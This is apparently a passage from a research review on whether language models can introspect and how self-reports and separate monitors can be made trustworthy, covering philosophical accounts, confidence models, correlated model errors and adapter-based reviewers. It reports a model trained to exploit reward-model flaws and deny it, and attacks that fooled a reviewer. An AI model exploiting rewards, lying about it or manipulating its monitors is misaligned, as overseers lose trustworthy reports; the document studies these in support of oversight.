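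Comșa and Shanahan use two cases to show what they count as introspection. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a short poem about elephants, described how it had composed the poem, and claimed to have read it aloud several times. They reject this as introspection because the model had no way to read aloud and was probably imitating human accounts of writing. In the second, Gemini 1.0 Pro at first denied having a sampling temperature. When the prompt explained that it had one, and the temperature was set to 0.5, the model noted that its replies were consistent and correctly estimated a low temperature. With the same prompt at 1.5, it failed to give a correct estimate. They accept the correct estimate as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature had affected the text on which the model based its estimate.

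Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, compares a model that estimates its temperature from its own text to people who read a paragraph they wrote earlier and judge from its style whether they were anxious when they wrote it. They may be right, but they could judge a stranger's paragraph the same way. Zakharova argues that real introspection is immune to *error through misidentification*. People can be wrong about whether they are hungry or anxious, but when they introspect, they can't mistake someone else's hunger for their own. The model can make this kind of mistake, because the text it reads could have come from another model.

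A model that can read its own internal states can still mistake someone else's words for its own. In Lindsey's experiment, adding a vector to Claude's earlier activations led it to claim the word "bread" as its own, though the experimenter had written it. Attention gives a model access only to activations from its own run, but some of these come from processing text that other people wrote, so the model still has to work out which words it chose.

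Zakharova objects more broadly that definitions of this kind cover ordinary self-regulation. The main target is François Kammerer and Keith Frankish's definition of introspection as representing one's current mental states in a way that can guide behaviour. A network of thermostats monitors its own readings, adjusts the heating and sends reports to a phone, yet nobody thinks it introspects. Kammerer and Frankish could reply that a thermostat has no mental states. Zakharova answers that the same mechanism could operate in a system that does have them, so their definition doesn't explain what makes only that system introspective.

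Zakharova also argues that language models lack a lasting subject to which the states could belong, because only a record of the conversation connects one step to the next. This understates the connection within a run, where later tokens can use earlier activations, but that connection still falls far short of the memories and lasting beliefs that connect the stages of a person's life. These objections matter less for monitoring than for treating self-reports as evidence of consciousness, since a thermostat can give useful readings without being a subject. The objection about misidentification still matters for monitoring, because a monitor that attributes one model's state to another gives the operator a false report.

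### A process that can fail on its own

Singh and colleagues set a stricter condition for introspection than the lightweight definition does. They accept that models may be able to infer their own states as Carruthers and Byrne describe, but think this is too easy to support claims of emergent introspection. They require a *second-order process*, a computation that takes as input a representation of another computation in the same system. This process must also be dissociable from the first-order one it represents, meaning that one can fail while the other works.

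Research on people suggests what a separate process for self-reports would look like. Two people may answer the same number of questions correctly, while only one is more confident when right than when wrong. Disrupting certain areas at the front of the brain can make people's confidence less accurate without affecting their answers. A failure in judging confidence can leave a right answer with the wrong level of confidence, whereas a failure in answering the question produces a wrong answer.

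For language models, Singh and colleagues want experiments inside the network, such as an intervention that disrupts reports about a task but not performance on it. Armstrong, whom they cite for the idea of inner sense, required only behavioural evidence in his tests for awareness of anger.

Dissociation is useful to an operator because a process that can fail separately might keep working when the rest of the model goes wrong. But Eckhardt and Lee showed that separately written programs can still fail together on hard inputs, and the same could happen to separate circuits in one network. An operator also doesn't need proof that a report comes from a second-order process before using it. Oldfield and colleagues' adapters run largely on the target's weights and detect the influence of hints almost perfectly, whatever kind of process they use.

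The accounts differ in what they imply about a report's dependence on the state:

| Account | How the report depends on the state | Role of the dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong | The state causes it | Harmless, and necessary for accuracy |
| Shoemaker | The state partly constitutes the belief behind it | Source of authority in a rational system |
| Burge | It contains the thought it describes | Source of authority, for present thoughts only |
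| Evans and Byrne | The person answers the same question about the world | Source of authority about the belief, but a defect when checking whether the belief is true |
| Carruthers | The state leaves evidence that the person interprets | Harmless, but the evidence can mislead |
| Comșa and Shanahan | The state causes it by any route, including through text | Harmless, and part of the definition |
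| Zakharova | The state and the report belong to the same subject | Source of authority, which inference from public text lacks |
| Singh and colleagues | A dissociable process represents the state | Harmless, but full reliance on first-order processing is a defect |

None of the sources of authority in the table applies when a model reports whether a hint changed its answer. The model can't make a "no" true by thinking it, and reconsidering the forum story doesn't reveal what it would have answered without the hint. It has to detect traces of the hint's influence or interpret the conversation. Both can go wrong, so the report's reliability has to be measured against known cases, as a probe's would be.

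## What do predictive-processing accounts imply about self-monitoring?

To report whether a hint changed its answer, a system has to combine traces of the hint's influence with what it already assumes about itself. *Predictive processing*, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input and uses the errors to correct its predictions, includes a formula for combining evidence with prior assumptions. Philosophers have extended the theory from perception to introspection, and a related model from psychology shows when a system can detect its own mistakes.

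### How prediction errors guide perception

In *The Predictive Mind* (2013), the philosopher Jakob Hohwy imagines a person in a windowless house who hears a tapping sound. It could come from a woodpecker, a burglar or loose water pipes. To choose between these hypotheses, the person has to consider how probable the sound would be under each one, and how probable each one was before the sound. A machine built to make tapping noises would explain the sound perfectly, but it is an improbable cause because few houses have one. Bayes' rule multiplies the two probabilities for each hypothesis and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In Hohwy's view, the brain is in the same position, because it receives only the effects of outside events and has to infer their causes, which it does unconsciously.

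In predictive-processing accounts, the brain needs a *generative model*, which represents how causes produce sensory input. The model predicts the input from its current hypothesis, and the *prediction error* is the difference between the predicted and actual input. Each of the model's several levels predicts the activity of the level below, while errors travel upwards and correct the predictions. Higher levels cover more general facts and longer periods. Wotton (2024), in *The Philosopher and the Beetle*, gives the example of a hypothesis that it rains every Friday in Atlanta. That hypothesis predicts rain this Friday, and the rain explains why everything is wet.

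The brain can also remove an error by acting. Someone who expects a mug on their desk and doesn't find one can change the belief or fetch a mug. Wiese and Metzinger (2017), in *Vanilla PP for Philosophers*, stress that the theory describes computations, which the brain might carry out in various ways. They add that supporters of the theory still disagree about several features.

### How precision decides between a self-model and a signal

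How far an error changes the estimate depends on *precision*, the inverse of variance. A signal that scatters little around the true value has high precision. Let m be the value the system expects, with precision Pm, and x the signal it receives, with precision Px. If both uncertainties follow bell curves and are independent, the most probable value e is the one that minimizes

Pm(e − m)² + Px(x − e)².

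Each term is a squared error multiplied by a precision. Setting the derivative to zero gives

estimate = (Pm·m + Px·x) / (Pm + Px).

Suppose a system's self-model predicts that a hint had no influence on its answer (m = 0), with precision Pm = 4, while an accurate inner signal indicates that the hint decided the answer (x = 1). If the signal's precision is 1, the precision-weighted estimate is 1/5, or 0.2. If the signal is as precise as the self-model, the estimate is 4/8, or 0.5. For an estimate of 0.9, the signal would need a precision of 36, nine times that of the self-model. A confident self-model can therefore largely outweigh an accurate inner signal.

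If the precisions are right, the formula gives the best available estimate, so this isn't a fault. It becomes a fault when the system is too sure of its self-model. If the self-model's precision should have been only 1, a signal with precision 1 should have moved the estimate to 0.5, and a system that stops at 0.2 underestimates the hint's influence.

Repeated signals can correct the mistake. After n independent signals of x = 1, each with precision 1, the estimate is n/(n + 4), which reaches 0.5 after four signals and 0.9 after 36. But the system also has to estimate how precise its signals are, and if it treats every contradictory signal as noise, the estimate hardly moves. In predictive processing, such discounting is a normal part of movement. Wiese and Metzinger explain that a person about to scratch their chin predicts the sensations of a moving arm while the arm is still at rest. For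 the movement to begin, the brain has to lower the precision it assigns to the signals that correctly indicate that the arm is at rest.

The brain need not calculate the fraction directly. It could start at e = 0 and repeatedly add a tenth of

Px(x − e) − Pm(e − m).

With Px = 1 and Pm = 4, the first three steps give 0.1, 0.15 and 0.175, and further steps approach 0.2. This is inference by error correction, because at each step the remaining errors determine the next change.

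### Hohwy's account of introspection

Hohwy applies the same scheme to introspection. Wilkinson (2015) explains in *Philosophy of Mind and Psychology Reading Group* that this requires hidden causes, their effects, and a generative model that can produce prediction errors. Hohwy concedes that the idea looks unpromising, since people have no sense organ for introspection and their experiences don't seem hidden from them. But experiences can differ from what people expect, as when a pain is sharper than they anticipated. Hohwy concludes that the brain must represent expected experiences as well as expected events.

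In his account, the results of perception cause the input to a second model, which predicts experiences. He compares this to double bookkeeping. Suppose someone turns on a lamp, expecting bright light, and finds it even brighter than that. Their hypothesis about the world, that the lamp is on, is correct, so the error has to change their model of how such a lamp looks to them.

Hohwy responds to the objection that it would be wasteful to experience everything twice. He argues that unexpected experiences require a model of experience, that people may notice this model only when its predictions fail, and that introspection is essential to how people interact. Wilkinson accepts the point about interaction but doubts the others, partly because feeling surprised is different from having a prediction error. An elephant on the lawn would surprise him, although his brain would quickly settle on the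 right hypothesis. When each eye sees a different image, perception switches between the two, which no longer surprises him even though his brain keeps producing prediction errors. A feeling of surprise is therefore uncertain evidence of a prediction error about experience.

Defenders can answer that the elephant was improbable just before it appeared, and that the feeling outlasts the initial error. That answer does not explain why the errors in the second case cause no surprise. Wilkinson also points out that he can pinch himself, predict exactly how it will feel, and still attend closely to the feeling. He understands why a brain would need to estimate the precision of its predictions, but not how it could have hypotheses about its own hypotheses. He prefers to explain knowledge of one's beliefs and desires as self-interpretation, much as Carruthers does. The system would then need no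 separate process for introspection, but its reports would still be fallible inferences.

### Schwengerer's account of self-prediction

Lukas Schwengerer (2018) extends Hohwy's account from experiences to beliefs, desires and intentions. He describes two connected strands of processing, one that predicts the world and another that predicts what the first will do. A belief in the everyday sense corresponds to a pattern of predictions and the behaviour they lead to. People believe that they have a belief when they expect this pattern in themselves. This belief about themselves can be knowledge if the process behind it is reliable and most of the predictions involved are correct.

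Schwengerer proposes that the second strand learns from its mistakes by predicting the person's actions, because comparing its predictions directly with the first strand's states would bring back the inner sense he wants to avoid. The brain can compare the sensations it expected from a movement with those that follow. A mismatch should change the self-model only when the first strand has little error of its own, since otherwise the mismatch may have come from the first strand.

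If this is right, people should sometimes be surprised by their own behaviour, and more often while their self-models are immature. Children's surprises should also differ from adults', because young children make coarser predictions. Infants can't report what surprised them, so Schwengerer used an experiment on adults by Reynolds and Bronstein (2003). Their subjects stepped from a fixed platform onto a moving sled 20 times, and learned to walk faster and lean forward. The experimenters then warned them that the sled would stay still and had them step onto it ten more times. The subjects still moved as if the sled were moving. Most expressed great surprise, although they confirmed they had understood and believed the warning.

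According to Schwengerer, the first strand still predicted a moving sled, while the second predicted, partly because of the warning, that the first would expect a stationary one. The experiment fits his account but is weak evidence for it, because Reynolds and Bronstein explain the same result without predictions about predictions. They propose that the knowledge people can state is separate from the system that controls learned movements. On either explanation, the subjects' sincere reports did not match the process that controlled their legs.

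Feedback from behaviour may also fail to correct a self-model. In an example from Christopher Peacocke, an administrator says foreign degrees are as good as domestic ones, but her hiring decisions show she doesn't believe it. Schwengerer suggests that if her brain is confident enough that she is fair, it will treat signs of bias as errors in the evidence. She would then keep her mistaken self-model however many biased decisions she made. In the formula, every sign of bias would have a very low Px.

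The reliance on bodily movement is also a problem because mental actions, such as directing one's thoughts, need not change the body or lead to any sensory event (Metzinger, *The Problem of Mental Action*, 2017). Schwengerer could reply that silent reasoning usually affects later behaviour, but this feedback would be late and indirect, and it would seldom show which step of the reasoning went wrong.

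### Is the self just another hidden cause?

In predictive-processing accounts, the brain infers a person's own traits and states as causes, the same way it infers what caused a noise outside. Hohwy's *The self-evidencing brain* describes the mind as cut off from its surroundings and from the rest of the body, knowing both only through inference. Anderson's *Of Bayes and Bullets* (2017) objects that the evidence for Bayesian processing in the brain doesn't support such a strong conclusion.

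Venter (2018) argues in *Representing the Self in Predictive Processing* that predictive processing leaves out the difference between knowing oneself from the inside and from the outside. Someone who sees their own hand grasp a mug in a mirror may mistake it for another person's, but they can't make this mistake when they feel their hand grasp the mug. Venter concludes that the self is not just one more object in the model. Schlicht and Venter (2019) likewise hold that people always represent themselves implicitly as the subject of an experience.

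A supporter of Hohwy could accept the difference and attribute it to the signals the brain receives. The brain receives signals from its own muscles and none from anyone else's, so its wiring would be enough to identify whose hand is moving, though the brain could still misjudge the hand's position. Similarly, Venter's distinction protects a monitor against describing the wrong system, but the monitor's description of the right one could still be inaccurate.

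### Fleming and Daw's model of confidence

A self-model can be wrong because its signals are noisy or because the system discounts them. It can also be wrong because the signals behind a judgment and those behind its evaluation contain the same error, a possibility Fleming and Daw (2017) examined in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*. Their model is Bayesian but doesn't depend on the levels and error signals of predictive processing.

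A person has to decide whether dots on a screen are moving left (d = −1) or right (d = 1). The decision depends on a noisy inner sample, X_act. If it is above zero the person chooses right, and otherwise left. A second sample, X_conf, supports the judgment of confidence. Both samples have the average d, their standard deviations are σ_act and σ_conf, and their correlation is ρ. Confidence is the probability that the choice a was correct, given the second sample and the choice itself:

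z = P(a = d | X_conf, a).

In the simplest case, which Fleming and Daw call *first-order*, the two samples are identical. If left and right are equally common and σ = 1, the probability of rightward motion given a sample X is 1/(1 + e^(−2X)). A sample of X = 0.5 leads the person to choose right with 73% confidence, and a sample just above zero leads to the same choice with confidence just above 50%. Any sample that makes left more probable also makes the person choose left, so their confidence can't fall below 50% and they can never conclude that they have probably made a mistake.

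The same happens in the general model when ρ = 1 and the two samples are equally noisy, because the samples are then identical on every trial. Both conditions matter. Suppose the samples are perfectly correlated but the second has half as much noise. If the dots move right and the first sample is −0.5, it lies 1.5 below its average of 1. The second then lies only 0.75 below, at 0.25. The person has chosen left, but a system that uses the relation between the samples can infer that the dots moved right, because this pair of values never occurs when they move left.

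With partial correlation, the second sample can contradict the choice even if it is just as noisy. Suppose that ρ = 0.5, both standard deviations are 1, the person has chosen left, and the second sample is 1. To calculate the confidence, one compares how probable this combination is under each direction:

| True direction | Relative probability of X_conf = 1 | Probability of choosing left, given that sample | Product |
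|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.135 | 0.50 | 0.068 |
| Right | 1 | 0.124 | 0.124 |

The confidence in "left" is 0.068/(0.068 + 0.124), or about 35%, so the person can tell that the choice was probably wrong. If both standard deviations are 1, people choose correctly on 84% of trials whatever the correlation. Counting an error as detected when confidence falls below 50%, the equations give:

| Correlation ρ | Errors detected | Correct choices wrongly flagged |
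|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 13% | 2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

The second sample is equally accurate in every row, so the share of errors the person can detect changes only because the sample's overlap with the first changes. Here ρ is the correlation between two pieces of evidence, while r is the correlation between two parties' errors. A high ρ tends to raise r.

More evidence can arrive after the decision. In what Fleming and Daw call the *postdecisional* model, the person adds this new sample to the old one. If the first sample was 0.2 and the new one is −1, the total is −0.8, which favors "left", so the person can recognize that "right" was probably a mistake.

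### What the experiments on people support

When a stimulus is stronger, people become more confident in their correct choices and less confident in their errors. Fleming and Daw showed that all their models produce this pattern, so it doesn't help to choose between them. But the first-order model can't explain error detection, since it doesn't account for how people often know at once that they have pressed the wrong button.

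The second-order model also makes the distinctive prediction that confidence should distinguish right from wrong answers better after a choice than before it, and should be lower overall. The choice helps to distinguish them because it depends on the first sample, so it carries information that the second may lack. In one of Fleming and Daw's simulations, the model's confidence is about 70% even when the second sample is exactly zero, because the calculation takes into account that the model's choices are usually right.

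Siedlecka and colleagues had tested this with anagrams, asking people how confident they were that a word was the solution. People who decided before rating their confidence distinguished right from wrong answers better than those who rated first. Their confidence was also lower, though not significantly. In two later experiments, reported in *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making*, the improvement appeared both times, but the drop in overall confidence appeared only in the second.

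In another study, Fleming and colleagues applied magnetic pulses to the premotor cortex, an area that prepares movements. Pulses that conflicted with a person's action lowered confidence in correct choices, and pulses that matched it raised confidence, but accuracy did not change. This suggests that signals about the action contribute to confidence, though Fleming and Daw say only that the result is potentially consistent with their model.

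Fleming and Daw also cite cases in which people judge their answers better than a first-order model allows. The score d′ measures how well people distinguish two stimuli, and meta-d′ measures, in the same units, how well their confidence separates right from wrong answers. If confidence used only the evidence behind the decision, meta-d′ could not exceed d′. Fleming and Daw regularly find that it does, and attribute this to additional evidence in the second sample. Maniscalco and Lau, who developed meta-d′, suggested that such scores may come from estimation errors or from people changing their standards during the task.

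The effect of correlation between the two samples is less certain. A competing model of confidence in memory predicts that a stronger correlation makes confidence more informative, because confidence then follows performance more closely. Fleming and Daw predict the opposite and propose experiments to decide between the models. Not every judgment about oneself needs a second-order process. *Judgments of agency are affected by sensory noise without recruiting metacognitive processing* compared first-order and second-order models of people's sense of control over their movements, and concluded that a first-order process is enough for these judgments.

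### Partly separate evidence is enough

In Fleming and Daw's model, the same equation describes a person judging their own choice and a person judging someone else's, and only the noise and the correlation differ. A monitor can therefore be closely coupled to the system it judges, or even be a level of it, as long as some of the monitor's evidence contains different errors.

The equation also shows that access and separation can substitute for each other. In the table, an internal rater with a correlation of 0.9 detects 13% of errors, while an outside observer whose evidence has twice the standard deviation but no correlation with the decision detects 12%. The outside observer's noisier evidence slightly outweighs the benefit of its independence.

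Hohwy uses a similar idea to explain why minds are private. According to Wilkinson, Hohwy compares the brain to a court, where one witness's testimony adds nothing if it only repeats another's. Witnesses are useful when their accounts are *conditionally independent*, meaning that once you know the facts, one account doesn't help you predict the other. Hohwy thinks separate modules provide this independence within a brain, and privacy provides it between people. Conditional independence corresponds to ρ = 0 in Fleming and Daw's model, but their calculations show that evidence can still be useful when ρ is well above 0.

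Partial separation helps only if the system's assumptions about its own reliability are reasonable. Fleming and Daw found that simulated raters with mistaken beliefs about the noise or the correlation were systematically overconfident or underconfident. In a later review, Fleming describes confidence as drawing on people's models of the world and of their own cognition, either of which may be inaccurate. A monitor could therefore receive a good second signal and still give it too much or too little weight.

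### How far the comparison with language models goes

The post *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* compares predictive processing with models such as GPT, equating the language model with the brain's generative model, the next token with sensory input, and the training objective with minimizing prediction error. The post also notes that predictive processing usually assumes that learning, prediction and action run continuously, whereas developers train a language model and then run it with fixed weights. The model's text may influence the world, but the model learns from the consequences only if developers include them in later training data.

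The phrase "prediction error" also covers two different operations. During training, a language model assigns a probability p to the next token, and its error is −log p. An algorithm uses this error to change the weights, which affects how the model processes later text. In a predictive brain, errors also revise the current estimate, as in the steps from 0.1 to 0.15 to 0.175. A language model in use has no built-in operation of this kind, so its inference need not work by error correction even though its training does.

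In a standard transformer, a higher layer can't send a prediction back to a lower layer and make it recompute its output within the same pass through the network. The higher layer's results reach the lower layers only through the tokens that the model writes.

These differences rule out the mechanism, but not every computation it performs. Three successive layers could reproduce the first three steps of the correction by adding 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025 to a value in the residual stream. A deeper layer could also compare a token with the prediction of it that an earlier layer made at the previous position. A network might learn either operation if it helped to predict text, but next-token training doesn't guarantee this. Transformer attention isn't evidence of either operation, because it moves information between tokens, whereas attention in predictive processing adjusts the precision of errors.

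Schwengerer's account applies least well, because his second strand has to keep learning from the system's own behaviour. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, notes that language models do not observe their internal states during ordinary training, so they have little opportunity to learn to report them. He supplied the missing feedback by training models to answer questions about states that researchers can check. For example, the models had to report how much probability they gave to the token that actually came next, which amounts to their prediction error, and the *entropy* of their predictions, a measure of how uncertain they were.

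Other questions are for *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token to a few of many small subnetworks. The model has to name the subnetwork that ranked highest for a given token in a given layer. In one such model, a random guess among 256 subnetworks would be right about 0.4% of the time. According to Geiping, models can learn to report these and other internal states without losing their general abilities. He compares the skill to proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are, because outsiders can check the models' reports.

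The training also has an advantage over Schwengerer's feedback from bodily movement. Researchers can record a model's internal states and compare its reports with them directly, so they don't have to wait for a mistake to show in its behaviour. Geiping argues that the labels should come from the current version of the model, because a model trained on outdated labels could do well only by guessing the state from the text.

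The arithmetic of precision and correlation applies to language models more easily than the theory of the brain does. A model's learned assumptions about itself may outweigh a signal in its activations. In Ferrara's experiment, Qwen always denied that anyone had altered its computation, but it was less confident in its denial when someone had. That would fit this account, but a high threshold for reporting changes would explain it equally well, so the result doesn't show that Qwen combines evidence by the precision formula.

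Fleming and Daw's result about correlation also applies to systems without a brain or downward signals. If a model checks its answer of 197 for 14 × 14 by repeating the calculation, its second judgment adds little, however confident it is. Calculating 14 × 10 + 14 × 4 could give it partly separate evidence, even though both methods use the same weights, as long as the mistake doesn't affect both.

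## What kinds of separation make a reader more trustworthy?

Besides using a different method, a reader can be separate from its target in its weights, in when it reads, in the labels that train it and in how developers use its verdicts. Designers can also combine readers that work differently.

| Separation | Dependence it removes or reduces | Dependence that can remain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
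| Separate weights | Shared computation | Shared failure on hard or misleading inputs | The reader has to translate the target's activations or do without them |
| Attachment after the run | Reactivity | Shared computation and shared failure | The reader has to work with whatever the run left behind |
| Labels from outside the model | Reliance on the target's own account | Reliance on how researchers made the cases | Researchers need cases with known answers |
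| No training signal from reader to target | The target's training dependence on the reader | The reader's training dependence on the target | Developers can't train on the verdicts |
| Several unlike readers | Reliance on one reader's errors | Errors common to all the readers | More false alarms and more computation |

### Separate weights and the loss of shared coordinates

A reader built from another model doesn't run the target's mechanisms, so a fault in the target's weights can't disable it directly. But it doesn't share the target's coordinate system, so it needs a translation matrix to read the activations. Even with one, readers built from separate models have described activations less accurately than readers closely related to the target.

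A translation can be accurate on average and still lose the states that matter most to a monitor. Suppose researchers choose the matrix with the smallest average error on 10,000 texts, and only one of those texts puts the target in a dangerous state. Losing that state completely would barely change the average, so the fitting does little to preserve it. The matrix also ties the reader to one version of the target, which brings back some training dependence.

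A separate model that reads only the text needs no translation, but it can't track a state that leaves the text unchanged.

### Different models often make the same mistakes

Even a perfect translation would not make the reader's errors independent of the target's. The precedent is an experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which separately written programs failed together about ten times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, though only for the problem they had set, according to their conclusion as quoted in the blog of Jack Ganssle, editor of *The Embedded Muse*. Some advocates of using separately written programs attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

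Brilliant, Knight and Leveson then studied the faults themselves in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (1990). Each program was extremely reliable on its own, but they concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce the faults behind the joint failures. In practice, extra versions may add to reliability but don't multiply it, according to a University of Washington lecture.

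Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing also cannot confirm independence for very reliable systems. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 runs, independence predicts a joint failure once in 10 billion runs. A billion tests would probably show no joint failures, even if they were five times as common as independence predicts.

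Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong, using 71 models on the HELM leaderboard and 349 on a Hugging Face leaderboard. On HELM, where every question had three wrong options, choosing among them at random would produce agreement in 33% of cases, but the models agreed in 60%. On Hugging Face, the figures were 13% and 42%.

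A checker that answers each question itself and flags any difference from the target's answer misses an error only when both give the same wrong answer. Suppose the checker is wrong on 37% of the questions that the target gets wrong. If their answers match 60% of the time when both are wrong, the checker misses 0.37 × 0.6, or 22%, of the target's errors. If that match rate were one third, it would miss 12%.

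Buying the checker from another company may not help much. On HELM, agreement between two models was about 2 percentage points higher when they shared a developer, and about 5.5 points higher with an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

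Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from a score that corrects for accuracy. Let c_obs be the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp the share expected if they err independently. The score is

(c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Two models that are each right on 80% of questions would, by chance, both be right or both be wrong on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of them. If they match in this way on 84%, the score is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. When the error rates are equal, as here, the score equals the error correlation r. Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and uses the probability each model gives to every option. Across 130 models, the more capable ones had more similar errors, even though the researchers compared each model only with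 others of similar accuracy from different developers.

Such similarity also affects models that judge other models. Judging without an answer key, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the free-text answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges in the study gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, and the effect persisted after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy.

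Some of the agreement may have harmless causes. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and a mistake in the answer key would mark two accurate models wrong for the same right answer. Both studies also cover only models from 2025 or earlier. They measure errors in answering questions, whereas a monitor for hints has to judge why another model gave its answer. The results are a reason to measure the overlap between a particular monitor and its target, but they can't replace that measurement.

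### Reading after the run

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) keep the target's weights and separate the reader from the target in time. The reader is an adapter that stays off while the target answers. A special token then switches it on, and an instruction specifies what to review. The reader writes a short assessment ending in PASS or FAIL, and the system deletes the assessment before the conversation continues. Oldfield and colleagues based the adapters in their hint experiment on this design.

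The reviewer is a copy that reads a finished run, so it can't alter what it reads. Its assessment never becomes part of the conversation, so it can't affect later answers either. Developers can therefore make the reviewer as suspicious as they like without changing the target's behaviour.

Dietz and colleagues tested the design on a version of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented flaws in a reward model and to deny doing so. Half of the test answers exploited a flaw.

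| Reviewer | Exploiting answers detected | Clean answers passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The audited model, without an adapter | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| The original Llama-3.3-70B, without an adapter | 46% | 98% | 72% |
| Adapter active while rereading the conversation | 97% | 95% | 96% |
| Adapter active only after the answer, trained on the original model's answers | 78% | 92% | 85% |
| Adapter active only after the answer, trained on the audited model's answers | 97% | 78% | 87% |

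The most accurate reviewer keeps its adapter active while it processes the conversation again, which changes the activations, so it doesn't read the states that produced the answer. A reviewer can read the unaltered states only if the adapter stays off until the special token, and accuracy then drops by about ten points. Dietz and colleagues suggest that an adapter active during rereading can amplify signs of misbehaviour for the later assessment to pick up. An operator would notice the difference mainly in false alarms. If one answer in 100 exploited a flaw, the reviewer in the last row would flag more than 20 clean answers for each exploiting answer it caught.

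The gap between 72% and 96% may overstate what access to the target contributes. Unlike the original Llama, the adapted model had been trained as a reviewer and had learned about the invented flaws. When the researchers switched on the adapter in an empty conversation and asked about hidden biases, the model often listed some of those it had learned. It could therefore have known which biases to look for and found them in the text of the answers. The researchers also trained each version only once and report results from the best of several instructions, so small differences between versions mean little.

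Attaching the reviewer after the run does not protect it from a misleading input, because it processes the same conversation as the target. In 30 attempts to manipulate only the target, the reviewer never passed a harmful answer. When an automated tester attacked the reviewer itself, it succeeded after about four attempts on average. Adding one sentence to the review instruction made a Qwen reviewer withstand 50 attempts, but changing the instruction did not help a Gemma reviewer.

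### Labels from outside the model

If researchers trained a reader on the target's own account of itself, the reader would learn to repeat that account, including its mistakes. The hint test avoids this by taking its labels from a second run without the hint. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes another way, in which researchers create the facts the reader must report. They fine-tune many copies of a model, each to show a known behaviour, then train a single adapter to describe the behaviour of whichever copy it is attached to. To reduce invented reports, a judge model gives reports on further copies a score from 1 to 10. The researchers then train the adapter further, favouring reports that scored at least 7 over reports that scored at least two points lower.

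Dietz and colleagues had no direct record of their targets' internal processing, so they gave the labeller information that someone reading only the answer would lack. The target did each task under a neutral instruction and under one designed to cause misbehaviour, such as an instruction to avoid upsetting the user. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 both answers, told it which instruction had produced each, and had it write the assessment that the adapter had to learn.

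An adapter could still learn to predict these assessments from surface cues in the prompt. To estimate this effect, Dietz and colleagues swapped the instructions, pairing each answer with the instruction that had not produced it. An adapter trained on Gemma-3-12B's own answers lost 9.2 percentage points of accuracy. A Gemma adapter trained and tested on Qwen's answers lost 4.5 points. Gemma had not written those answers, so this adapter could not draw on Gemma's reasoning behind them. The researchers attribute the 4.7-point difference to knowledge of the model's own reasoning. They call the estimate approximate, and it assumes that surface cues matter equally in both sets of answers.

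A reader may also come to depend on how researchers planted the behaviours. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) applies an introspection adapter to behaviours trained with different settings. Some of the fine-tuning used more trainable parameters and skipped the last layers of the network, whereas the original work had trained every layer. To test whether skipping those layers could explain the adapter's failure, the researchers trained those layers too and kept the other settings fixed. An operator doesn't know how a real unwanted behaviour entered the weights, so a reader should be shown to work on behaviours planted in several ways.

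### When the target changes

A frozen reader can become unreliable when the model it reads is retrained. Suppose a property shifts the activations one unit along some direction when it is present and one unit the opposite way when it is absent, with noise of standard deviation 1. A probe along that direction has an AUROC of 0.92. If retraining rotates the property's direction by 60°, the old probe picks up only half of the difference, because cos 60° = 0.5, and its AUROC falls to 0.76. At 90°, its AUROC is 0.5, which is chance. The probe still returns a score for every run, and no single score shows that anything has changed.

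Retraining might instead add the same amount to every score. The AUROC would then stay at 0.92, but the old alarm threshold would produce too many alarms or too few. Tests on newly labelled runs can reveal both problems, so each update of the target requires a new set of labels. Light fine-tuning may not require a new probe, since it often leaves most directions unchanged.

A model that learns to explain itself changes through that very training, which is why Li expected that developers might have to keep regenerating its labels. In later work with three colleagues, she found a case in which old labels were enough. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B to predict how its answer would change without a certain cue, such as a hint. All the labels described the model as it was before this training. The training minimized

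explanation error + λ · behaviour drift.

The explanation error is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the labelled explanation. The drift term measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from the original ones, and λ sets how strongly training penalizes this.

The behaviour still drifted a little, so the old labels were wrong about the current model on some test cases. On these cases, the explanations matched the current behaviour more often than they matched the labels, even though the model had never received a label describing its new behaviour. They matched the current behaviour 79% of the time for hints in multiple-choice questions, 82% for judgments of forum stories and 63% for refusals of requests. Guo and colleagues call this *introspective coupling*.

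The effect depends on conditions that the researchers only partly understand. With λ at zero, the behaviour drifted further and the explanations matched the old model better than the new one. In another experiment, the researchers generated fresh labels throughout training and randomly made a chosen share of them wrong. Coupling appeared when at least 70% of the labels fitted the current behaviour, and explanations became poor when 60% or fewer did. Using only a Llama model's labels also produced coupling, even though they agreed with the original Qwen model's labels on only 53% of examples. With Llama's labels, explanations were 69% accurate instead of 88%. Llama's labels differed systematically from Qwen's, which may be why the 70% threshold did not apply.

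Coupling also extended to behaviour that the explanation labels did not cover. Guo and colleagues trained the model to answer nonsense questions without training it to explain those answers. The model then correctly predicted the effect of removing a hint for 90.5% of these questions and 79.8% of new nonsense questions.

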